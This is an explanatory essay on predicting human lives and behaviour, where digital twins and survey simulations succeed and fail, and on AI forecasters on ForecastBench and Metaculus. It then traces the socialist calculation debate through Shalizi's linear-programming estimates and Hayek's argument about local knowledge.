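A prediction that ignores the individual entirely would already score 75% on the scale that produced the well-known 85% figure. The interviews add about ten percentage points of raw accuracy. Some of that gain is fairly easy to get, because participants directly state the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions in their interviews.

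A model can also predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 90% of the time and no the other 10%, depending on mood. Two of their answers will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. A model could therefore score more than 100% on this scale.

The model did worse on economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger. Given both the interview and the survey answers, its predictions were off by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated people were too inclined to maximise their earnings, and more information about the individual did not fix this. What people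 say about themselves seems to be much less useful for predicting what they do with money.

### Digital twins

Companies and researchers call these simulations "digital twins" and hope to test products or policies on them. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins built from detailed personal data correlated only modestly with their human counterparts, about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence. The correlation was lower still with a simpler persona (0.145) or no information about the person (0.080).

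Other researchers had reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated them differently. Suppose Ann rates holidays 5 out of 5, cleaning 3 and tax forms 1, while Ben gives them 4, 2 and 1. If a model predicts 5, 2 and 1 for both, its predictions will correlate highly with each person's answers across the three questions, but they won't show that Ann likes holidays more than Ben does. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* instead calculated the correlation across people for each question, which is what a company needs if it wants to know who will buy its product.

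Park and colleagues responded to this criticism in their revision. When they gave Claude only a person's demographics, its answers matched the person's 61% of the time and those of a simulation told nothing about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and survey data, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and the generic simulation's 64%, so it had captured something about the individual beyond a stereotype. On survey questions with ordered answers, the correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.64, compared with 0.76 between people's own first and second answers.

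Predicting someone's attitudes from their other attitudes is probably easier than predicting their behaviour in a new situation, which may explain much of the disagreement. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) takes a narrower approach and learns which of a person's past answers matter for a particular task. Its evidence supports predictions for new people and new products, but only for questions about pricing.

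### Averages are easier, with exceptions

Language models look much better at predicting the average result of an experiment. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants. In a typical survey experiment, different groups see different messages, and the effect is the difference between their average answers. The researchers asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to answer as many different Americans would, and compared the simulated groups in the same way. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, notes that many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model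 could not have memorised them.

Groups are easier to predict than individuals because individual errors, such as those from Bella's bad luck and Lola's good luck, largely cancel out in an average. In the GPA example above, the model missed every child by 0.4, but its predictions of 2.8 for the first two children and 3.2 for the last two exactly matched each pair's average. If individual outcomes typically differ from a correct group prediction by 0.4, and do so independently, the average of 100 people will typically differ by only 0.4/√100 = 0.04. For this reason, Garip (2020) argues in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us* that much of social science remains valid despite the Fragile Families result, since researchers can still describe groups and find causes.

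Averaging does not remove an error that the predictions share, though. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with simulated people, the best-informed simulations exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, although their correlation with the real effects was 0.92. Correlation does not depend on scale, so predictions of 5, 10 and 15 correlate perfectly with true values of 1, 2 and 3. A researcher who used such simulations to plan an experiment would recruit far too few participants. Similarly, the simulated players in the economic games were too rational on average as well as individually.

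Training on real answers can reduce these errors. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies outside the training data.

Some group predictions also look accurate because the groups are alike. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measured error as the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the real and simulated distributions to match. On new questions from familiar surveys, its system was off by 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a conventional statistical model and 5.6% for assuming that every group answers like the country as a whole. Most of the AI's apparent accuracy was therefore available from the national figures.

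Some outcomes are easier to predict, even for individuals. Height and household income at 15 are fairly predictable because the survey had measured both before. Children who are tall for their age at nine usually still are at 15, and better-off families tend to stay better off. Participants in the Park study answered the surveys soon after their interviews, so little could happen in between, whereas the Fragile Families models had to predict six years ahead. Asking people about their plans also improved predictions of whether a given person would have a child.

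Group size explains much of how accurate a prediction is, but accuracy also depends on how far ahead the prediction is, how stable the outcome is, whether the data include something close to that outcome, and whether the model makes the same mistake about everyone.

### Whether people predict better

None of this shows that AI is worse than people at these tasks. The Fragile Families Challenge did not ask teachers or social workers for forecasts. A human expert chose the variables for the four-variable benchmark, but the predictions came from a regression.

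People have rarely predicted more accurately than algorithms in studies that compare the two. An earlier study found that ordinary people could predict whether defendants would reoffend as accurately as statistical algorithms. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated it in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms were more accurate on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people did not immediately learn whether each prediction was right, and judges rarely get feedback that quickly.

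Language models have done well in similar comparisons. GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters at predicting the results of the experiments that Hewitt and colleagues collected. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* bases its finding on essays by people born in Britain in 1958.

The best human predictions came from the people whose lives were being predicted. In the Dutch competition, people's stated plans predicted births better than most of the survey models did, and the registers did not record those plans. Institutions can often get this kind of information by asking, but only if people trust them enough to answer honestly.

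## Forecasting political and economic events

Elections, wars and interest-rate decisions could be easier for AI to forecast than the course of a family's life, because they leave a large public record that a program can read, while much of what shapes a family's life is private. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor nevertheless predicted that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

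They argue that computers beat people at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few other tasks depend so much on speed. World events are partly random, so they think forecasting has a high irreducible error and "human performance is essentially near that limit". Their prediction applies especially to teams of trained people who have simple software to help them. They admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely actually happen.)

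### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score forecasts of yes-or-no events with the Brier score:

B = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by June, and Ben gives 60%. If it falls, Ana scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Ben scores 0.16. If it survives, Ana scores 0.64 and Ben 0.36, so Ana does worse because she was more confident. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

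Even an ideal forecaster cannot reduce the average squared error to zero. Suppose the best available information supports a 70% chance. A forecast of 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, and any other forecast will do worse. A forecast of 90%, for example, will average 0.25. The 0.21 is irreducible error, and Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people already come close to the irreducible error on political questions.

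### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the main test of AI systems against superforecasters, people whose forecasts of world events have been among the most accurate in large, scored tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, explains how the benchmark works.

Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public statistics such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions from forecasting websites such as the prediction market Polymarket, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract shows how likely traders think the event is.

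Raw Brier scores are misleading because some forecasters face easier questions than others. For each market question, the organisers therefore subtract the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one round. On the 57 market questions settled since then, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Their adjusted score is −0.017, where a negative score means more accurate than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from how well AI models did on them.

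AI started well behind human superforecasters. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, an adjusted overall score of 0.117, where lower is better. A year later, an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.102, still 0.017 behind the superforecasters. Extending the trend, the paper estimates that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. Other estimates varied widely. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

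Cowen was much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that the top AI system, from the British start-up Cassi, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, would appear by chance 41% of the time. Two xAI entries had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and a Google DeepMind entry had 0.14. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters.

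A test with few questions can miss a real difference between two forecasters, so a high p-value does not prove that they are equally good. The institute warns that its human forecasts date from 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable as they age. The latest AI systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions, so comparing them depends entirely on the adjustment for difficulty. Dominus checked whether the mix of market questions in 2024 had favoured the humans and found almost no effect.

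The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but does not appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that another single round would soon go out of date in the same way. The company, which sells superforecasters' services, adds that language models have not matched its forecasters in its work for clients, though it calls that sample small.

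### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus provides a more direct comparison, because its professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. Ten professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it together. The bots answer in the last 90 minutes without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions and combines their answers into a team forecast.

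If an event happens, the bot team's score against the professionals is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table's figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The right-hand column restates each average as an example in which the professionals gave a 70% probability to an event that then happened.

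| Season | Bot team's average score | Equivalent bot forecast |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | 69.8% |

The uncertainty ranges for the first four seasons overlap, so the apparent decline up to mid-2025 may be noise, but the improvement since then is large. By summer 2026, the difference between the two teams was far too small to show that either was better (p = 0.935). But the best individual people were still ahead of the best individual bots, and took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone together.

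AI forecasting improved faster than Metaculus had expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would outperform its professional forecasters by mid-2027, but it based this on a leaderboard of models using a standard prompt, which are weaker than the best bots.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Two months earlier, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

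The winner, Jeffrey Liang, was a hobbyist in Texas who had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his system. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But a cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot, and the people who enter may not be the world's best forecasters. The professional series is better evidence of how AI compares with the best human forecasters.

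### How the leading systems work

Most of these systems use ordinary language models such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers add a program, which forecasters call a scaffold, to guide the model through the research. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for each. It then collects recent documents, discards irrelevant ones and asks several models for a forecast. Another model reads their reasoning and produces a single forecast. If this differs a lot from a market price, a model reviews it. Bastani and colleagues report that this last step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. xAI used a much simpler method. It gave Grok the question and some search tools, and averaged eight forecasts.

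Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. If a parliament has passed its budget on time in six of the past ten years, 60% is a sensible starting estimate, and news of a split in the governing coalition might lower it. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus similarly prompts its own bots to consider how much time is left and what would happen if nothing changed, then to describe one way the event could happen and one way it could fail to.

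AI can look up far more base rates than a person has time for. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, describes how Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, but a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. The author therefore no longer thinks AI's weaker judgement will hold it back.

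Averaging several forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. Suppose two models give an event 50% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.01, or 0.13 on average. Their combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Adding more models does not always help. In summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, much worse than the team of ten, probably because it included weaker bots.

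Developers can also test a system on past events while hiding the outcomes, then change its instructions and try again. People can't practise this way on an election whose result they already know. These tests are less reliable than live ones, because later information can leak into the search results. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's researchers distrust claims that AI has matched superforecasters when the evidence comes only from past questions.

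In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, expert human forecasters found that the agents' main failures of strategic reasoning were in judging political and business leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would do what they said. Players of the board game Diplomacy need the same skill, but they can question an ally before deciding whether to trust them.

### Comparing AI with market prices

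ForecastBench shows every entrant, human or AI, a recent market price for each market question, so an entrant could do fairly well by copying it. Dominus tested 527 entrants against the market and found that 442 were demonstrably less accurate. None was demonstrably more accurate, after allowing for the few that would look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so, beating the market's Brier score by 0.022 and 0.017. Either result would be statistically significant if it were the only one tested.

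Entrants saw prices from ten days before the deadline, but the benchmark compares their forecasts with prices on the deadline itself. This was a harder test than beating the prices they saw, because the later prices were more accurate (0.077 against 0.084, where lower is better). About a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard scored better than copying the older price would have, though some of these may have been lucky.

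Still, many models clearly owe much of their accuracy to the price. ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without it. Dominus gives the results on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Dominus also cites Good Judgment's reply to the parity report, which gives a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and the prices it saw.

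The superforecasters also saw the prices, so the comparison with them is fair in that respect. But parity on these questions means the best AI system and the best people improve on a crowd's estimate by similarly small amounts. It does not show how well either would do on questions no crowd has considered, such as whether a particular supplier will go bankrupt, and firms face many such questions.

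Some people have nevertheless made money by betting with AI. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market, an average gain of about 5% a day. Another company, FutureSearch, made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio between June and September 2026.

These profits are compatible with Dominus's results. A trader can skip the many markets where the price is about right, whereas ForecastBench averages over all of its questions. Half of its market prices are within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Alexander adds that AI can search hundreds of small markets a week for mispriced bets that people have not had time to correct. The developer told Alexander that he could not multiply his money by the same factor again, because his AI had already taken most of the easy profits. People who lose money with AI also have less reason to tell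 reporters about it. The profits are good evidence that AI can quickly find errors in some prices, but weaker evidence that it understands politics better than the best human forecasters.

### Forecasts that could guide decisions

Everything so far concerns ordinary forecasts, such as whether a party will win an election, but someone running an institution usually wants to know what will happen if they act. They can ask this in two ways, which can have opposite answers.

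Suppose half the years are bad for business and half are good, and a firm cuts its prices in 80% of bad years and 20% of good ones. In a bad year, the chance that revenue falls is 60% if the firm cuts prices and 70% if it does not. In a good year, the chance is 10% with the cut and 20% without. Cutting prices therefore lowers that chance by ten percentage points in both good and bad years.

| Type of forecast | Question | Chance that revenue falls |
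|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Will revenue fall? | 40% |
| Conditional | If we learn that the firm has cut prices, will revenue fall? | 50% |
| Conditional | If we learn that it has not, will revenue fall? | 30% |
| Causal | If the firm cuts prices whatever the year, will revenue fall? | 35% |
| Causal | If it keeps them whatever the year, will revenue fall? | 45% |

The conditional forecasts are correct, but a manager who used them to set prices would keep prices high and make things worse. Revenue falls more often after a price cut because price cuts usually come in bad years. Hospital records can mislead a program about treatments in the same way. Anyone who manages a firm or sets public policy needs the causal forecast.

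Prediction markets are poorly suited to causal forecasts because they can only pay out on events that people observe, and nobody observes what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way. AI can at least attempt such forecasts. In a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a method that makes a separate forecast for every combination of background conditions, then compares forecasts that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no conditions would require 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but fairly manageable for AI. The method works only if the list includes the conditions that matter, and Alexander knew of no study of how well it works.

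About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Experts there told Alexander that AI was probably still behind top superforecasters. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* that Cassi disputes this for its own system and says it already sells conditional forecasts to institutions.

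Researchers can check causal forecasts in a game because they can replay it. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, an empire-building strategy game modelled on Civilization. Computer players start a game, and the researchers stop it partway through and write a report on the state of the world. The AI system under test reads the report and forecasts what will happen later in the game, such as whether the Romans will have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60. The game then continues, which shows whether the forecast was right.

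To answer a causal question, the researchers can make two copies of the saved game and change one thing in one of them. Suppose they give the Romans a new alliance in one copy and play each copy 100 times. If the Romans keep their capital in 60 games with the alliance and 45 without it, the alliance raised their chances by about 15 percentage points. The researchers would know within hours that a system that forecast an effect of 40 points was badly wrong.

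More capable models may not always forecast better. *Is Capability a Liability?*, a 2026 paper that uses the same benchmark, reports that they made worse forecasts when accuracy mattered most. Freeciv games include sudden wars and conquests, so a forecaster who is too sure that a trend will continue scores poorly.

Freeciv is also much simpler than a real society. Its computer players do not read forecasts and change their plans, as voters and investors sometimes do. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which presents a newer Freeciv benchmark, states that good scores do not validate policy recommendations for human societies. Real experiments are a better check where they exist, and GPT-4's successful predictions of survey experiments were causal forecasts of a simple kind. But nobody can run the same merger twice, which limits how much can be learned about causal forecasting in large institutions, even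 if the best possible forecasts would be good.

### Longer horizons and AI's own progress

The Metaculus Cup covers four months, while a pension fund or a defence ministry has to plan for decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that people probably still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

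Alexander asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, though all three could be wrong for the same reason. The AI's advantage here was speed and price, since FutureSearch's answer took five minutes and cost $8, while a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

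Both people and AI have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. AI has since solved one. Alexander reports two explanations from people in the field. One is that the errors share a cause, since a forecaster who is too cautious about AI in general will get many related questions wrong. The other is that base rates work badly in a field that changes this quickly. Subject knowledge also does not guarantee better forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions asked in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

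### Is human performance near the ceiling?

We would expect parity between AI and human forecasters if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction were right. We would also see parity if AI were on its way to becoming much better than people, since its performance would have to pass the human level at some point.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks it is possible to do only slightly better than the best human forecasters. The study found that markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football games and 6% on box-office revenue. If thousands of traders with money at stake could add so little, most of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sports leagues match teams closely to keep results uncertain. Markets improved on a constant guess of 50% by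 only 0.04 Brier points in sports, whereas Metaculus professionals improve on it by 0.13 on their mostly geopolitical questions.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters at about 70%, but he expects the improvement to be limited. He considers an event that will happen but that a good prediction market gives a 50% chance. He estimates that the best possible AI would give it a 54% to 62% chance on average, based on three rough analogies, including how far chess programs have surpassed people. That improvement could be valuable to an investor or a government, but most of the uncertainty would remain.

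The ceiling on accuracy is also not fixed, because irreducible error depends on the information a forecaster has. A system that reads election returns in Amharic has information that most human forecasters lack, so even if people are close to the ceiling for what they have time to read, AI may have a higher one. More computation still seems to help. In spring 2026, Metaculus tested eight models with and without extra reasoning, and the version that reasoned longer scored higher in all eight cases.

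The bot team's improvement between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance. AI may already be levelling off, or one season may be too short to show a trend. Alexander expects the answer to become fairly clear within a year and decisive within two. If AI does level off near the best human forecasters, political forecasting will have a limit that applies to people as well, so it will not be a distinct barrier for AI.

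## Planning a whole economy by computer

The claim that an institution can be too complex to run by calculation is much older than AI. Since 1920, economists have argued over whether a socialist government could plan a whole economy without markets, a dispute known as the socialist calculation debate. A planner needs to forecast what each plan would cause and have a way to tell which result would be best.

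### The dispute over socialist planning

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). One of his examples was a government deciding whether to build a railway. In a market economy, an engineer can add up the cost of the steel, land and labour in money and compare it with what the railway would save. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody trades them, so they have no prices and the planner cannot tell whether the railway would use up more than it is worth.

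Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936–37) that planners could find prices by trial and error. A central board would announce a price for steel, and factory managers would treat it as fixed. The board would raise the price if managers asked for more steel than the mills produced, and lower it if steel piled up. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange added that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second.

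In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) responded to Lange's side of the argument. He accepted that economists had worked out the mathematics of the best plan, but said that nobody could collect the facts to put into it. Much of what matters is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. This knowledge changes constantly, and people often could not report it as statistics. Prices let others benefit from it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without needing to know why.

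One objection to planning a whole economy by computer is that the calculation is too large, and a separate one is that nobody can gather the inputs. C4SS, an anarchist think tank, notes that people often conflate the two.

### A plan as a linear programme

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich turned planning into a precise calculation in 1939, while working on a problem in plywood production. His method, linear programming, finds the most valuable combination of outputs that the available inputs allow. In symbols, the planner chooses the outputs y to

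maximise v · y, subject to Cy ≤ x

Here v lists the value of each good, C lists the amount of each input needed to make one unit of each good, and x lists the amount of each input available.

Suppose a workshop has 100 metres of cloth. A coat is worth 60 and needs 4 metres, a shirt is worth 20 and needs 2 metres, and people want at most 20 coats in total. Coats produce a value of 15 per metre and shirts produce 10, so the workshop should make coats first. Twenty coats use 80 metres, and the other 20 metres make ten shirts. The total value is 20 × 60 + 10 × 20 = 1,400.

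One more metre of cloth would make half a shirt, worth 10. That figure is the *shadow price* of cloth, the amount that a little more of the input would add to the value of the best plan. Lange's board was looking for prices like this. A manager who knows the shadow price can make good decisions without seeing the whole plan. For example, the manager can reject a scarf that is worth 15 and needs 2 metres, because the cloth is worth 20 elsewhere.

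### Shalizi's estimate

With two goods, the answer takes a minute by hand. Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would take for a whole economy. Shalizi, a statistician, used the best guarantee then available for the leading algorithms. The number of arithmetic steps is proportional to

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

where n is the number of goods, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, the total grows roughly as n^3.5. A plan with 1,000 times as many goods therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

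The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, down to particular ball bearings and sizes of brown shoe. In 2012 a good commercial program could solve a planning problem of that size on a desktop computer in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With only 1,000 locations there are 12 billion goods, and the computing time rises from one second to 30 billion seconds, or about 1,000 years.

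Shalizi also considered some shortcuts. Accepting a rougher answer barely helps, because the computing time depends on ε only through its logarithm. Allowing an error of one in 100 instead of one in 10,000 only halves the time. Computing only the prices, as Lange proposed, is as hard as computing the plan. Splitting the economy into parts and planning each separately would be much faster, but the parts all compete for the same workers. If the planners ignored such connections, each part would behave much like a firm.

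### What faster computers and algorithms change

Estimates like this quickly become outdated. According to a 1960s paper in *Red Plenty*, the novel about Soviet planning that prompted Shalizi's essay, computing a plan with 50 million variables would take about 100 million years. At the speed Shalizi assumes, it would take about two and a half minutes.

Progress since 2012 shortens the 1,000 years less than one might expect, because Shalizi's figure of one second already allowed for about a decade of faster chips. Using a bigger machine should help more. The largest supercomputers do roughly a million times as many calculations per second as a desktop, and a planning program that could use even a thousandth of that advantage would take one year instead of 1,000. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, doubted that this would be easy, because the known ways to divide the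 work among processors needed a special structure that economies probably lack. Newer methods weaken this objection. PDLP, a solver Google researchers introduced in 2021, mostly multiplies a matrix by a vector, which many processors can do together.

Better algorithms can matter more than better chips. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Chips had become about 1,000 times faster, and algorithms about 43,000 times. In 2019 Cohen, Lee and Song proved that a linear program with n variables can be solved in time that grows only as about n^2.37. At that rate, a problem that takes one second would take about 150 days with 1,000 times as many variables, although their method was theoretical, not a practical program.

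In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to one of the most famous questions about linear programming. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier guarantees were "weakly polynomial", meaning that the limit on the number of steps grew with the number of digits in the data as well as with the number of goods and constraints. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so its limit does not depend on the number of digits. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) also reports the algorithm.

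This probably changes very little for economic planning. A factory's capacity rarely takes more than a few digits to write, and the difficulty in Shalizi's example comes from the 12 billion goods. "Polynomial" also covers very slow algorithms, such as one whose steps grow as n^10, which would be far worse for planning than the ones Shalizi considered.

Theoretical guarantees are a poor guide to actual running times. The simplex method, one of the oldest ways to solve linear programmes, is much faster than theory can explain (Huiberts 2026, *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*). Shalizi's estimate of 1,000 years extrapolates from a worst case, and a real economy might be easier to plan.

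Much of an economy is not linear, which is a harder problem. In the workshop, an extra metre of cloth made half a shirt, which nobody can wear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway whether it carries one passenger or 200, so the planner has to decide whether to run it at all. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Approach New Speed Limit for Seminal Problem* (2024) explains that each added yes-or-no choice doubles the time needed to test every combination. Thirty possible flights already give more than a billion combinations. The worst case is not typical, since airlines still use whole-number programming to schedule crews. But the new algorithm does not apply to these problems. Fixed costs are also a problem for markets, because they tend to produce monopolies.

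### Cockshott and Cottrell's reply

The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell argue that planning is already feasible. In a 1990 paper, Cockshott pointed out that each product uses only a few of the millions of possible inputs. If a typical product needs k inputs, a computer can work out what n products require in time proportional to k × n × log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. The computer starts with a guess, calculates how far the resulting output falls short of the target, corrects the guess, and repeats the process.

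Shalizi replied that this solves an easier problem. In the workshop, Cockshott's method would start from an order for 20 coats and ten shirts and calculate that the order needs 100 metres of cloth. It would not work out whether that was the best order, or choose between two ways of making a coat. Cockshott later wrote papers that state the full problem, but according to Shalizi they do not deal with how much longer it takes to solve.

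The difference in time is enormous. Each row below assumes that a plan for 12 million goods takes one second.

| Task | Growth in steps | Time for 12 billion goods |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best plan, with Shalizi's guarantee | n^3.5 | About 1,000 years |
| Find the best plan, with the 2019 guarantee | n^2.37 | About 150 days |
| Add up the inputs for a plan already chosen | n | About 17 minutes |

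Shalizi himself describes the obstacle as one of "scale, not principle". A government would also need only a plan that does better than markets, which fall well short of the optimum. The size of the calculation therefore looks like a weak reason to think planning will stay impossible.

### Choosing what to maximise

No algorithm supplies the values v. If a shirt in the example were worth 35 instead of 20, shirts would earn more per metre than coats, so the workshop should make 50 shirts and no coats. A planner has to set such values for every good in the economy. Kantorovich avoided setting values by assuming that the proportions were already fixed, such as three nappies for every towel, but someone still has to choose those proportions.

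Economic planning is limited by the difficulty of specifying its goals. Shalizi argues that no individual could hold real preferences over billions of goods, and that voters could at most choose between summaries, leaving officials to settle the details according to their own values. Markets settle these details by giving more weight to people with more money, which is also a choice of values.

Cockshott and Cottrell have a partial answer in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). People would earn tokens for their work and spend them on consumer goods. Shops would set prices at which all their stock would sell, and planners would make more of whatever sold for more than the labour it took to produce. This would give planners regular feedback about what people want, although Shalizi cannot see how it differs from a market.

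### Whether data can replace local knowledge

Hayek's objection applies to the facts about production (C and x) as well as to what people want. Soviet planners struggled even with the facts they received. *Planning Problems in the USSR* (1973), a book that *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016) draws on, quotes a researcher who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% building models.

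Sensors and purchase records now capture much of the information Hayek thought would stay local. A shipping company can see which of its vessels are half empty, and a supermarket chain can find out within seconds that its shop in Leeds has run out of milk. In *Information and Economics: A Critique of Hayek*, Cockshott and Cottrell argue that firms already keep much of their production data on computers, where planners could collect it. They add that managers need more than prices to plan production.

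Language models may also capture skills that workers never wrote down. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a customer-support firm that gave its staff an AI assistant trained on past conversations. Staff resolved 14% more problems per hour on average, and new and less skilled workers improved by 34%, apparently because the assistant passed on what the best workers did. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue more generally that AI can turn local knowledge into something a central office can own and process, which would favour larger firms and more centralised decisions.

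Other economists think this misses the harder part of Hayek's argument. *On the Feasibility of Technosocialism* (Boettke and Candela, 2023) argues that the knowledge that planners need does not exist apart from the market, because people produce it by buying, selling and competing. A record of what people bought at last year's prices does not show what they would give up for a product nobody has sold yet. A factory manager may not know how to save coal until it becomes expensive and he or she has to find a way.

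Park and colleagues' results support some of this, since their simulated people predicted real-money choices no better than the average choice did. But firms launch products that nobody has sold before, using forecasts and small trials to decide how many to make. A planner could run trials too, so the knowledge may be missing partly because of a limit on learning, which more experiments could reduce.

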